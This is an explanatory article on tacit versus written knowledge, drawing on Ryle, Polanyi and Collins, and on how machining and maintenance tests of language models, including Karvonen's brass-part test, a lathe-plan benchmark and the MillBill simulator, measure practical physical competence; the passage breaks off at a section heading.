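# Tacit and practical physical knowledge in language models, compared with textbook knowledge, and how to test it

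## What is tacit knowledge, and how does it differ from what textbooks say?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people show in what they do but have not put into words, or cannot fully. A cyclist who can't explain how they stay upright has it, and so does a technician who sees at a glance that a sample has gone wrong. Textbook knowledge consists of written rules, values and procedures that a reader can recite. Skilled physical work, such as cutting metal, repairing machines or running experiments, draws on both. Philosophers and sociologists have written about the difference since the 1940s, and it matters in practice again now that people ask language models for advice on skilled physical work.

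A language model is a program that produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge collection of books, papers, manuals, websites, forum posts and other writing. They then train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings and tasks whose results a computer can check. Many current models also learn from images and sound. Most of what a model learns about a trade therefore comes from what somebody recorded.

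In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) argue that the written record has a large gap because experts settle a great deal in conversation, inside small closed groups, before anyone writes it up. Collins, a sociologist, has studied laboratories since the early 1970s. In one of his earlier studies, gravitational-wave physicists decided not to follow up a paper that one of them called professionally done, because they had never heard of the author or the journal and something in the style put them off. Someone who had only the paper would have had little basis for reaching the same judgment.

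Developers and researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Practical competence is hard to judge from a score alone, so a good benchmark also has an expert baseline. This is the score of qualified people on the same test under stated conditions, such as how long they had and whether they could look things up. For example, a model that gets 70 per cent of maintenance questions right has done poorly if working technicians get 95 per cent, but impressively if they get 60 per cent.

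### Knowing that and knowing how

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the distinction its classic form in *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1945). He attacked the view that a person acts intelligently by first considering a rule and then obeying it. He argued that considering a rule is itself something people do well or badly. If every intelligent act needed an earlier intelligent act of considering a rule, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could ever begin.

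He illustrated the point with chess. A clever player teaches a poor one every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The poor player can recite them all from memory and may still play stupidly. The right maxim may not come to mind when he needs it. Even if it happens to, he may not see that it fits the position or how to apply it. A further maxim about when to use the first one does not solve the problem, because he can misapply that one too.

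Ryle held that one can always, in principle, state why a skilled person tends to succeed, so he did not claim that know-how cannot be put into words. But someone can know these reasons and still lack the skill, and many skilled people have never heard them stated.

Philosophers still argue over whether these are two types of knowledge. Snowdon questioned the idea in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, a later address that borrowed Ryle's title. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* warns that much of the recent debate has misappropriated Ryle, if not misunderstood him. The outcome matters less for testing than the fact that, whichever side is right, a chess player can know every maxim and still play badly. An examiner who asks only for the maxims will not find this out.

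### Knowing more than one can tell

In *The Tacit Dimension*, Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He gives the argument behind the phrase in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), a paper he wrote for physicists. He observes there that someone may ride a bicycle perfectly well with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how they keep their balance.

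He explains this by distinguishing two ways of being aware of something. We can attend to it, or we can rely on it while attending to something else. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and if he looks at the bat, he loses the stroke. A blind man feeling his way with a stick relies on the jolts against his palm but notices the object at the far end. People can describe what they attend to but often cannot describe what they rely on, and turning their attention to it spoils the performance.

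Polanyi had some experimental support. Psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects came to expect a shock when they saw those syllables, but picked the wrong ones when asked which syllables preceded shocks. In a related experiment, some subjects avoided the shocks consciously. So the same knowledge can be tacit in one person and explicit in another.

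He accepted that a motion study can identify some of the movements that make up a skill. But the performer could already make those movements before the study, without being able to name them, and a learner who practises them one by one still has to find the knack of combining them. Similarly, an instructor can point and explain, but the pupil must still work out something the instructor has not managed to say.

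Some of Polanyi's examples of tacit knowledge are not physical skills. Textbooks list the symptoms of each disease, but he called that knowledge useless until the student has learnt to apply it at the bedside. The same applies to naming an insect species or recognising a face.

### The laser that nobody could build from the papers

Collins ran the best-known test of these ideas in a laboratory setting, although he had not heard of Polanyi when he began. He followed physicists who were trying to build a TEA ("transversely excited atmospheric") laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it early in 1970. Such a laser needs an electrical discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at that pressure the current tends to jump across in an arc. The Canadians used pulses too short for an arc to form. The device was neither large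 nor especially costly, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. A working laser was easy to recognise because its beam could make the laboratory wall smoke.

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports on seven British laboratories that Collins located in the summer of 1971, and on the North American laboratories from which the technique for building a TEA laser came. Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, and none had succeeded. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or taken in someone who had worked in one. In his 1985 book *Changing Order*, Collins added that no scientist succeeded if their informant was a "middle man" who had not built the device himself.

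In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins gave a simple example of what the papers left out. People who worked from a circuit diagram naturally stood the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long. The lead's inductance (its resistance to a sudden change of current) was then too high for the laser to work. Anyone who had seen a working laser would have built a frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

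Written information could also mislead by being too exact. One source laboratory supplied equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and left the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not overcome the difficulties. But another British group had filed the shapes roughly from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

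The study shows that the published record of the time was too thin, but it doesn't rule out that a fuller text could have been enough. The early articles were weak instructions because their authors mainly wanted to establish priority. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that a published article contains "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". A later article was much fuller, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that set out to build from it began by telephoning its authors. Collins allowed that a laboratory might conceivably succeed from print alone. The capacitor is good evidence that a text could have been enough, since Collins explained it in a few sentences in 2021.

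### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

Collins eventually decided that his early work had treated several kinds of tacit knowledge as one. *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) divides it into relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody took the trouble. Collins says in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers, that it is tacit "for no deep reason", either because someone is keeping a secret or because the expert does not realise what the learner needs to be told. The position of the capacitor is an example, and so, by his account, was much of what the laser builders knew.

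Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, and balancing on a bicycle is the standard example. A scientist may be able to describe the mechanics of balance in writing, but a beginner who reads the description will still fall off.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living and working among others. Riding the same bicycle through traffic requires it, because the rider has to know what other road users expect. Collins also gives the example of a master baker. A machine can do much of the baker's work, but people who share the baker's world must still judge how far a loaf may stray from the ideal and be acceptable. He thinks that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but sees no way at present to do the same for collective knowledge.

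*Collins's Taxonomy of Tacit Knowledge* (2015) questions both Collins's definition of relational tacit knowledge and his name for it. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* goes further, arguing that Collins confuses a logical claim about what understanding requires with a factual claim about what groups possess. Relational tacit knowledge is the kind that matters most for language models, and the least mysterious. Where a model lacks it, the solution may simply be for someone to write it down.

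Real work usually mixes these kinds of knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a measurement that a Moscow group had reported for some twenty years and that Western laboratories could not match until the summer of 1999. The Moscow group had found that a sapphire crystal keeps vibrating for an extraordinarily long time once set in motion. To measure this, they hung the crystal from a thread in a vacuum, where even the slightest friction at the thread would damp the vibration. A team in Glasgow matched the result only after a Moscow scientist had worked beside them.

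Some of the missing knowledge was already in print. The Russians' book mentioned that a film of fat, such as pork fat, was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also showed a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a schematic. The Glasgow group had been using much longer threads. The right amount of grease was harder to convey, because no vocabulary exists for it. One of the experimenters could explain that the crystal wobbles with too much grease and that the thread sticks and slips with too little. But he judged the right amount by looking at the band of grease left on the crystal, and said he had a feel for what was enough.

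### Talking about the work and doing it

Collins spent so long among gravitational-wave physicists that he argued with them about sources of noise in their detectors, although he was not a physicist and could not have built a detector. He used the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to talk competently about a practice without being able to do it. In *Expertise Revisited I*, Collins and Evans (2015) say that people acquire this expertise through long immersion in practitioners' conversation, which gives them an understanding of the practice but not the ability to do it.

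Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) define it as the ability to contribute to an area of practical accomplishment. A surgeon or a toolmaker has it, and normally has interactional expertise too. Collins et al. admit that the border between the two is unclear in places. For example, a scientist who reviews a colleague's grant application is mostly talking, yet clearly contributes.

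Collins and Evans conjecture that someone with interactional expertise alone could, in principle, become so fluent that no test involving only language would distinguish them from a full practitioner. They call this the strong interactional hypothesis. After nearly a decade in the field, Collins once passed as a gravitational-wave physicist before a panel of judges. The test conditions favoured him, because the organisers banned mathematical questions, edited out signs of personal style and told the judges to consider only the substance. Collins and Evans concede that the hypothesis may be wrong and is hard to prove or disprove.

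Even a weaker version of this claim is a problem for written tests of practical knowledge. If someone who talks well about a job can score nearly as high as a good practitioner, a high score doesn't by itself show that the candidate could do the job. There is a separate dispute about whether a language model can learn even the talker's competence from text, without ever taking part in conversation.

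### Five abilities that a test should keep apart

"Practical knowledge" covers several abilities, and a candidate may have some without the others. The working division below is this reference's own, and the examples come from the sapphire and laser studies.

1. Stating a rule. The thread needs a film of fat where it touches the crystal.
2. Recognising, unprompted, that a rule applies. A reading comes out low, and the experimenter thinks of the grease although nobody has mentioned it.
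3. Knowing when a rule fails. A final measurement needs a very high vacuum, but trial runs do not. The Glasgow group pumped for about two and a half hours before every run until their Russian visitor showed them that they could halve the time.
4. Judging whether a plan is physically possible. A laser wired exactly as in the diagram will not work if the capacitor stands on the bench.
5. Carrying it out by hand. Someone has to leave the right amount of grease on the crystal.

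Ryle's poor chess player has the first ability but lacks the second and third. The fourth and fifth involve the material world, where a plan can be correct in everything it covers and still fail, for example because a machinist's clamp sits in the path of the cutter.

Written tests can easily measure the first ability, which is one reason so many tests measure only that. Collins and Evans call its lowest level "beer-mat expertise", which Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes as enough for pub quiz questions.

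A written test can check whether someone recognises which facts are relevant, but only if the wording doesn't give them away. Asking what part grease plays in the measurement reveals that grease matters. A better question describes the apparatus and the low reading, and asks what to do next.

Testing the third ability requires cases in which the usual answer is wrong. Collins and Thorne describe a weakness of language models that they call overshadowing, in which one answer is so common in written sources that a model repeats it even after a small change to the question makes that answer nonsense. They also report that particular examples soon stop being useful as tests. ChatGPT failed an altered version of the three-door game-show puzzle in 2023, but models were getting it right about a year later. Collins and Thorne attribute this to what people had since written about the puzzle, or to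 corrections made by hand, rather than to better reasoning. The change in results doesn't show which explanation is right, so a new case that nobody has discussed in print gives better evidence.

A written test of the fourth ability is only as good as its description of the situation. If one of the unsuccessful laser builders had written an exam question about the device, he would have included the circuit diagram but left out the length of the lead, because he did not know that it mattered. Even the most experienced candidate could not then have spotted the fault. Drawings and photographs help, as does an answer key from someone who has tried the plan on real equipment.

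Testing the fifth ability requires someone to watch the work or measure its result, because even an excellent description of how to grease the thread doesn't show that the candidate can do it. A language model with no machine to control can affect this ability only through the person who follows its advice.

### Why "tacit" and "practical" do not mean the same thing

Much practical knowledge is fully written down, such as a table of cutting speeds or the Russians' remark about pork fat. There is also much tacit knowledge that has nothing to do with handling objects. Collins gives the example of school algebra, where a pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, though no teacher spends a lesson on it. The physicists who set aside the unorthodox paper were also using tacit knowledge when they read it.

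Test results are easy to misread if tacit knowledge is confused with knowledge that has been written down. A model that gives bad advice about a repair may lack something no mechanic has ever put into words, or it may lack a line from a manual, and the wrong answer looks the same in both cases. Good advice can be ambiguous too. A model that now warns a laser builder to keep the capacitor lead short may have worked that out from the physics, or may have learned it from Collins's explanation in its training text. The advice helps the builder either way, but only working it out from the physics would show that the model can handle a physical problem whose answer nobody has published.

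## What goes wrong when a model plans how to machine a simple part?

Machining is a good trade for examining textbook and practical knowledge separately, because a plan can give every cutting speed correctly and still be impossible to carry out. Adam Karvonen's *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks* (April 2025) describes what happened when he asked a series of language models how to make a small brass part. Karvonen is an AI researcher who has also machined prototype rocket engine parts for Blue Origin and Ursa Major, so he could judge the plans himself.

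He had been giving the task to new models since the release of GPT-4 in 2023. The ones he named in 2025 were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7, OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o1-pro, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are old now, and the next section gives later results. His list of errors is still useful because he explained each one in enough detail that a reader can check much of it with a sketch or some arithmetic.

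### The part and the machines

The part is a brass rod 3/16 of an inch (4.76 mm) across and more than ten times as long as it is wide. It has fine threads, a shoulder (a step where the diameter changes), two flats cut into opposite sides near one end, and a hole running across it near the other end. Each model received a picture and dimensions and had to write a detailed plan for making the part on two computer-controlled machines, a lathe and a mill.

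In turning, a lathe spins the work while a cutting tool moves along it and shaves it to a smaller diameter. On a mill, the work stays still and the cutter spins. Karvonen allowed a lathe whose tool moves only along the bar and towards its centre. It can make the round surfaces, but the flats and the cross-hole need the mill. The mill he allowed moves in three directions but always approaches the part from the same side, so the machinist has to reposition the part to cut a different side.

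Workholding is how the machinist clamps the part for each step. On a lathe, one end of the bar often sits in a collet, a slotted sleeve that closes evenly around it. If a lot of the bar sticks out of the collet, the machinist may support the free end with a tailstock, which presses a pointed "centre" into a small hole in the end of the bar. A bar without enough support bends away from the tool or vibrates against it. This vibration, called chatter, spoils both the surface and the dimensions.

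According to Karvonen, most machinists in a shop that makes prototypes or small orders would consider this part routine. It was much simpler than the average part at the two shops where he had worked.

### Errors of sight

A model can write a bad plan because it misread the picture or because it misunderstands how metal is cut. Karvonen tried to separate these two causes. He never saw the Anthropic or OpenAI models give a reasonable description of the part. They missed the flats or the holes, or described nonexistent holes running lengthwise through the rod. Their plans also had many errors, but he could not tell which ones came from the misreading, so he set those plans aside.

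He had seen essentially no improvement on this point in these companies' models in two years. Yet many of the same models scored as well as or better than some human experts on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions about images.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better. In about one attempt in four, it identified most of the main features and invented none. It sometimes noticed that the two flats sit exactly opposite each other, which Karvonen himself had to look closely to see. It always missed the flats' rounded corners, which a machinist needs to know about when choosing a cutter. It sometimes invented a slot, or threaded holes across a rod too thin to hold the threads. Karvonen could still examine the physical reasoning in the plans based on its better readings, and all the errors below come from Gemini.

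### The missing warning about a slender part

Gemini consistently failed to mention that such a long, thin part would bend and chatter. Karvonen cites a common heuristic that a part needs special attention once its length exceeds three times its diameter, and this part's length is more than ten times its diameter.

Kip Hanson, a manufacturing consultant, published the heuristic in Cutting Tool Engineering in 2002, writing that bending tends to set in as the part's length-to-diameter ratio approaches 3:1. The bending leaves the part tapered and makes the tool chatter, and at worst the part climbs over the tool and either chips the tool or shears off. Cutting Tool Engineering's *Cuckoo for Swiss machining* also gives 3:1 as the limit for ordinary turning. Christina Bramlet, in *Consider L:D When Choosing A Lathe For Small Parts*, reports a lathe maker's advice to switch at 4:1 to a Swiss-type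 lathe, which feeds the bar through a close-fitting guide so that the tool always cuts right beside a support.

When Karvonen raised chatter himself, Gemini suggested standard remedies. So it had the first of the five abilities, stating a rule, but not the second, recognising unprompted that the rule applies. A test that only asked "How do you prevent chatter on a long, slender part?" would have missed this failure.

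A formula from introductory engineering courses shows how much the warning matters. If one end of a rod is fixed and a force pushes sideways on the other, the free end moves by

δ = FL³ / (3EI), where I = πd⁴ / 64.

Here F is the force, L is the length sticking out, d is the diameter, and E is the stiffness of the material, about 100 GPa for brass. Karvonen reported no forces, so suppose that the tool pushes sideways with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of two litres of water. The tip of a 4.76 mm brass rod then moves about 0.008 mm if the rod sticks out by three diameters. At ten diameters it moves about 0.29 mm, or 37 times as far, because the movement is proportional to the cube of the length.

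As the rod bends away from the tool, the tool removes less metal than intended and leaves the diameter too large by up to twice the distance the rod moves. Modern Machine Shop's *Banking On A Swiss-Type* notes that the bending grows as the tool works further from the chuck, the clamp that grips the bar. The finished part is therefore tapered.

The formula also helps to explain why some trade sources set the limit at 3:1 and others at 4:1. Bending rises steeply but smoothly with length, so no ratio marks a sudden change from safe to unsafe. Bars with the same ratio can also bend by different amounts. Under the same force, halving both a bar's length and its thickness doubles how far its tip moves. Chatter also depends on factors that a formula for steady bending leaves out, such as spindle speed and tool shape.

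### The tailstock

Gemini's main remedy for chatter was a tailstock, the usual choice for a long part. Hanson wrote that a part that can take a live centre (one that turns with the work) will have no trouble with chatter or taper, though some parts are too small for one. Karvonen considers the brass rod one of these exceptions. Its end leaves little room for a centre, and he expects the pressure along the rod to make it bow, like a stick of spaghetti pressed at both ends. If he is right, Gemini failed at the third ability, knowing when a rule fails.

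This item on his list is among the more debatable, because he relied on his judgement and took no measurements. Euler's buckling formula suggests that a straight, uniform brass rod of this diameter, clamped at one end and supported by a centre ten diameters away, would take more than 20,000 newtons to buckle, and the brass would crush before then. But the real part has thinner sections, and a centre that is slightly off the axis bends the rod as soon as it presses on it.

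*turning small dia brass*, a thread on a model engine builders' forum, gives some practical support for Karvonen's doubts. A beginner there was turning brass to a diameter of about 0.200 inches over a length of 2 inches, almost the same job, and complained that it flexed even with a live centre. A tailstock may therefore not be enough for such a part, but the thread doesn't show that it makes matters worse.

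### Why one deep cut can be gentler than many light ones

The usual written advice for slender parts is to cut lightly, so that the tool pushes on them less. For example, *CNC* (Dasarathi, 2025), a guide on a machining-software company's site, tells machinists to reduce the depth of cut and the feed rate as the length-to-diameter ratio rises. Karvonen prefers the opposite approach, which Gemini never proposed. He would start with a bar 3/4 of an inch (19 mm) thick and cut it down to 3/16 of an inch in a single deep pass.

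A single deep pass makes sense because the metal between the tool and the collet, which has to resist the tool's push, is still 19 mm thick. The tool starts at the free end and works towards the collet, leaving the thin finished section hanging free on its other side, where nothing pushes on it. Many light passes thin the whole length a little each time, so by the last pass the tool is pushing on a rod that is already close to its final diameter.

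Stiffness rises with the fourth power of the diameter. The thick bar has about four times the diameter of the finished part, so it is about 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff over the same length.

A deeper cut does raise the force. Going from 19 mm to 4.76 mm means cutting about 7 mm deep, against perhaps half a millimetre for a light pass. If the force grows in proportion, the tool pushes about fifteen times as hard, with roughly 300 newtons instead of 20. The bending formula then gives these movements at the tool:

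| Diameter of bar between tool and collet | Distance from collet | Sideways force | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.76 mm | 14.3 mm | 20 N | 0.008 mm |
| 4.76 mm | 47.6 mm | 20 N | 0.29 mm |
| 19 mm | 47.6 mm | 20 N | 0.001 mm |
| 19 mm | 47.6 mm | 300 N | 0.017 mm |

Even with fifteen times the force, the thick bar moves about a seventeenth as far as the thin one.

Karvonen describes this as a common technique that mentors teach and that contradicts the usual guidelines, but people have also written it down. On the model-engine forum, MuellerNick called the single pass from stiff stock "an old trick". In *turning small dia brass*, a member named Florian recommended one large cut over several small ones for the same reason, that the thick stock is more rigid. He would then take off a final 0.05 mm. He also recommended a very sharp tool without a rounded corner, because rounding directs more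 of the force sideways.

Commercial shops use the idea as well. Modern Machine Shop explains that a Swiss-type lathe generally has to cut to the final depth in one pass because it has little freedom to pull the bar back for another. Hanson describes "balance turning", in which two tools on opposite sides of the bar cut almost together, so their sideways forces partly cancel. In his example, the first tool takes a 3/4-inch bar down to 9/16 inch, and the second, just behind it, takes it to 3/8 inch.

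A model could therefore have learned the method from scattered posts and articles, or worked it out from the bending formula. Some shop knowledge can be derived from physics, even if a machinist learns it from a mentor and never sees the derivation. Here, anyone who knows the physics can derive the method once they think to ask how stiff the bar is where the tool pushes. Gemini had the dimensions but did not bring up stiffness. It may have been able to calculate the bending, but Karvonen doesn't report asking it to.

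After doing this calculation, a machinist still has a lot to find out at the machine. In the December 2018 thread *Machining small diameter, high l/d ratio parts "one shot"*, a beginner named Ross Lloyd asked a model engineers' forum whether he could go from 12 mm to 4 mm in one pass on a small hobby lathe. By the fourth-power rule, his stock was 81 times as stiff as the finished part. He doubted that the lathe had enough power for a cut 4 mm deep, or that its tool holder was rigid enough. Someone warned in reply that such a heavy cut might need some testing to get a good surface, and that even a professional would have to explore an unfamiliar machine first.

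### Steps that nobody could carry out

Other errors concern the fourth ability, judging whether a plan is physically possible. The clearest example is Gemini's most common way of holding the part on the mill, which used a collet block. This is a block with a collet inside, which the machinist grips in a vise and can turn to present another side of the part. The plan was to clamp one end of the rod in the block, machine the flats and holes near the other end, and then turn the block by 90 degrees to drill the cross-hole. But the cross-hole belongs at the clamped end, and the block still covers that end after the turn, so the drill can't reach it. The machinist would have to take the part out and hold it somewhere else.

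The individual steps are ordinary. The mistake is losing track of where the collet block is, not lacking a rule about collet blocks. Karvonen says the mistake should be obvious to anyone who walks through the setup in their head.

Gemini also planned to cut a square shoulder right against the face of the collet with a standard turning tool. The tool's shape keeps it from reaching into that corner. Machinists use a grooving tool, which cuts square shoulders, or a back turning tool, which reaches the surface from behind. But a grooving tool can push harder on the part, which brings back the risk of bending and chatter, and a back turning tool often requires more of the bar to stick out.

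Andy, a mechanical engineer, found a related mistake in a later test, *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. The models used an ordinary cutting tool where a machinist would typically choose a grooving tool. He explains that a right-handed turning tool traditionally cuts with its left edge, so one shouldn't plunge it in to cut with the right. He admits that marking this as wrong is "quite picky".

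Before drilling the cross-hole, the machinist makes a shallow dimple with a short, stiff spot drill, because a small drill tends to slide off a curved surface. Gemini sometimes listed this step as optional, though Karvonen considers it close to essential on a rod this thin. Gemini also often specified a standard spot drill, a quarter or half an inch wide. The hole is very near the larger-diameter shoulder, so a tool that wide would probably hit the shoulder before its tip had centred the hole.

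Karvonen says he has run into this problem too. On a small brass part the result may only be scrap, but he has seen several bad crashes from the same failure to check clearance, and caused a couple. So this error does not separate the model from a competent machinist as clearly as the collet block does. To compare them, one would need to know how often working machinists make the error when they plan from the same picture.

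Karvonen also lists some smaller errors that belong under the second and third abilities. Some of Gemini's plans measured the second operation from the rough end of the bar instead of a machined surface, which puts the features in the wrong place relative to each other. Others let the finished part drop when the tool cut it free, which could damage the fine brass threads. The question mentioned neither problem, and the plans did not account for them. Gemini also suggested clamping the part by its threads, with thin metal shim to protect them, but Karvonen says these threads are too fragile to clamp even with shim.

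The test did not cover the fifth ability, carrying out the work by hand. Karvonen considers writing a plan one of the easiest parts of the job, and he suspects that models understand even less of what is hard to describe in text. He attributes the failures mainly to a lack of recorded data about physical work.

### How much weight the test can bear

Karvonen tested one part and was the only judge of the plans. Having a single judge hardly matters for an error like the collet block covering the hole, which anyone can see from a sketch. It matters more for the tailstock and the deep cut, where experienced people disagree.

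People disagree about how to turn a thin part, so a different judge might have passed a plan that Karvonen would mark down. Lloyd's part was 4 mm across and 25 mm long, more than six times as long as it was wide. Several of those who answered him thought it needed no special method, and one said it was "not a particularly long, thin job". Another had just turned a stainless steel valve stem of about 4 mm by 44 mm, using separate roughing and finishing tools and moving the work further out of the collet partway through. Lloyd decided to push the bar out of the collet a little at a time and finish each short length before the next. The beginner with the brass rod did the same, 3/8 of an inch at a time, and called the result "not real pretty". For small diameters, Hanson recommends a box tool, which supports the bar on rollers while it cuts.

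Karvonen scored the plans informally, writing that Gemini made an error "usually", "often" or "sometimes" without giving the number of attempts or a score for each model. His descriptions show that Gemini made these mistakes, but they are too imprecise to establish how often it made them or to measure a small improvement from one model to the next. Andy's later test instead checks every plan against 30 to 50 pass-or-fail points. Karvonen also didn't ask other machinists to write plans under the same conditions, so there is no expert baseline. He doesn't report machining a part from any model's plan, so his objections are predictions of what would happen.

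He also published his own plan for the part and explained each error. As with the three-door puzzle, a newer model that succeeds may have learned the published answer, so a new part with the same trap would be a better test. Failure on the old part is easier to interpret, because the answer has been online since April 2025.

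## How well do the models of 2026 do on machining and maintenance?

Karvonen has kept giving the brass part to newer models, and in 2026 he reported almost no progress. They recognise more of the part's features, but he sees little or no improvement in their spatial and mechanical reasoning, even in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. For example, a model from DeepSeek spotted the hole that runs across the rod, which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had mistaken for a slot. But the DeepSeek model's plan was to drill the hole with the rod standing upright, which would send the drill along the rod instead of across it.

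These examples come from one man and include no counts. Tests with a fixed scoring rule give a better idea of how often models succeed, and by late 2026 such tests existed for lathe work, milling and building equipment maintenance.

### Lathe plans from a drawing

Andy, a mechanical engineer and co-founder of Amodo, built his lathe test over a weekend from two engineering drawings. A model receives a drawing and writes out the machining operations in a fixed format, so that a program can compare the plan with Andy's answer key. Each part has 30 to 50 checks, including the order of the operations, the choice of tool, and where each cut starts and ends. For example, roughing cuts, which remove most of the metal, must come before finishing cuts. The score is the percentage of checks the plan passes.

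A plan that scores 90 per cent on this scale usually leads to a scrapped part, because one mistake tends to spoil everything after it. For example, if the plan leaves out resetting the digital readout of the tool's position after the end of the bar is cut flat, every later length is wrong. Some plans that scored between about 95 and 100 per cent had only harmless faults, such as using a four-jaw chuck where a three-jaw one would have been quicker to set up. But plans in that range usually had at least one error that would ruin them, so Andy treats most scores below 100 per cent as failures.

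If a plan has 40 checks and a model passes each one 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 13 per cent of its plans (0.95⁴⁰) will pass them all. To get half its plans completely right, it would have to pass each check 98.3 per cent of the time. In practice the checks are not independent. A plan without proper support for the bar fails several at once, so Andy expects scores to jump when models start to apply a few skills consistently.

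He concluded that frontier models can "sometimes" plan a simple part, but no model produced a complete working plan for the harder of his two drawings. The models often returned nothing his program could score, apparently because they got lost in long reasoning. Claude Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, was particularly prone to this.

Every model avoided a trap that Andy had set in the choice of raw material, every time. One of the bars on offer was 28 mm thick and 75 mm long, which is big enough to contain the part but leaves only 5 mm for gripping the bar and cutting the part off. This result looks better than Gemini's record with the collet block in 2025, but the bar problem is easier. A model can reject the short bar by subtracting one length from another, while the collet block problem requires it to track a quarter turn in three dimensions.

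The models also usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of the permitted range of sizes. They withdrew the tailstock before cutting the part off, so that the part would not be trapped. The drawing calls for a thread 10 mm across, and a machinist first turns the bar slightly thinner than that because the thread swells as the tool cuts it. Only a few attempts allowed for this.

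The models often missed consequences that appear only several steps later. When turning the outside of a part, a machinist cuts at least 2 mm past the part's end to leave a clean space for the tool that will cut it off. Most models, with the exception of Gemini, left out this extra length more often than not. Some plans also left out the tailstock or did not reset the readout, although the same models used both correctly elsewhere. The models could therefore apply these rules, but did not reliably recognise when they applied.

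Andy's answer key requires tailstock support, while Karvonen marked down the same advice for his much thinner brass rod. A model that recommended a tailstock for every long part would pass the first test and fail the second. Neither test alone shows whether a model knows when that advice fails, but a test that included both parts could.

Andy also let the models review their own plans. In one version he just asked for a review, in another he listed what to consider, and in a third he added 20 lines of hints about common mistakes. None of these reviews improved the scores. If the errors had been just careless slips, the hints should have helped with at least some of them.

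The test is small, with two parts and one author, Andy, who says the scoring catches most mistakes but isn't perfect. Andy reports no scores from machinists and did not use the plans to machine any parts.

### A hundred parts in a cutting simulator

*MillBill* (2026) reports a much larger test with newer models. Each task gives the model a file with the exact three-dimensional shape of a part, the block it starts from, its material and a list of 75 cutters. The model writes programs in G-code, the instructions that move a computer-controlled machine. Each program mills the part from one side, and 90 of the 100 parts need more than one program. Because the model gets the exact shape rather than a picture, it can't make the image-reading errors that spoiled many of the plans for the brass part.

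The researchers gave the task to agents built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. An agent is a model that can use tools, and these could write and run code to calculate the cutter's path. Each agent was limited to two dollars and 80 turns per part and received no feedback on its programs.

MillBill is also an agent, but it divides the work differently. A specially trained neural network recognises features such as holes and pockets. Conventional software then chooses the sides to cut from and plans the machining according to standard shop practice. A small open model, Qwen3.8-27B, can then revise the operations, tools and cutting speeds. The software calculates every movement, simulates the cutting and reports any errors. The model can then correct the plan and try again, up to three attempts in all.

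To score a program, the simulator takes the starting block and removes everything the cutter passes through. It then tests 600,000 points spread over the surface of the intended part. At each point, it looks for metal at four distances outwards and four inwards, up to 0.1 mm. If there is metal at all four outward positions, the program has left too much. If metal is missing at all four inward positions, the cutter has gone too deep, which machinists call a gouge. The score is

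score = (surface area with neither fault) / (total surface area),

averaged over the parts. A block that nobody has cut already scores 9.3 per cent, because some of its surface coincides with the finished part's.

| Method | Surface within 0.1 mm | Gouged | Metal left on | Parts scoring 100.0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 agent | 83.0% | 4.8% | 12.3% | 14 |
| GPT-6 Astra agent | 94.3% | 1.5% | 4.2% | 29 |
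| MillBill | 97.4% | 0.5% | 2.1% | 1 |
| MillBill without its language model | 97.0% | 0.8% | 2.2% | not published |

The Astra figures cover 99 parts because the scoring failed on one. The last column is counted from each part's published score, which is given to one decimal place, and on this count MillBill drops from first place to last. The Astra agent got far more parts completely right than MillBill and scored higher on 52 of the 99. Its average was lower because some of its programs did very badly, including one that left only 1.1 per cent of the surface within tolerance. MillBill's parts were nearly always close but almost never completely right. The order also depends on the tolerance, and at 0.05 mm the Astra agent leads by 90.2 per cent to 89.3.

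MillBill also had simulator feedback that the other agents lacked. With only one attempt, it scored 95.6 per cent, so more than half of its lead over Astra came from the later attempts.

Most of MillBill's score comes from its standard plan and the software's own corrections, which left 97.0 per cent of the surface within tolerance without the language model. Adding the model raised the score by 0.35 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.68), improving 43 parts and making 23 worse. Choosing the right sides to cut from mattered far more, since cutting every part from above lowered the score to 66.4 per cent. When the same Qwen model had to write its own code, it scored 7.9 per cent on the 82 parts for which it produced a usable program, less than the uncut blocks scored.

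The agents that wrote their own code made most of their mistakes when converting coordinates for a part lying on its side or allowing for the size of the tool. A machinist's experience would help to catch these errors of geometry and bookkeeping, but a lack of shop knowledge did not cause them. The 94.3 per cent result therefore shows that a frontier model can write most of the geometric software for such a job within a two-dollar budget.

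### Why 94 per cent of the surface is not 94 per cent of the parts

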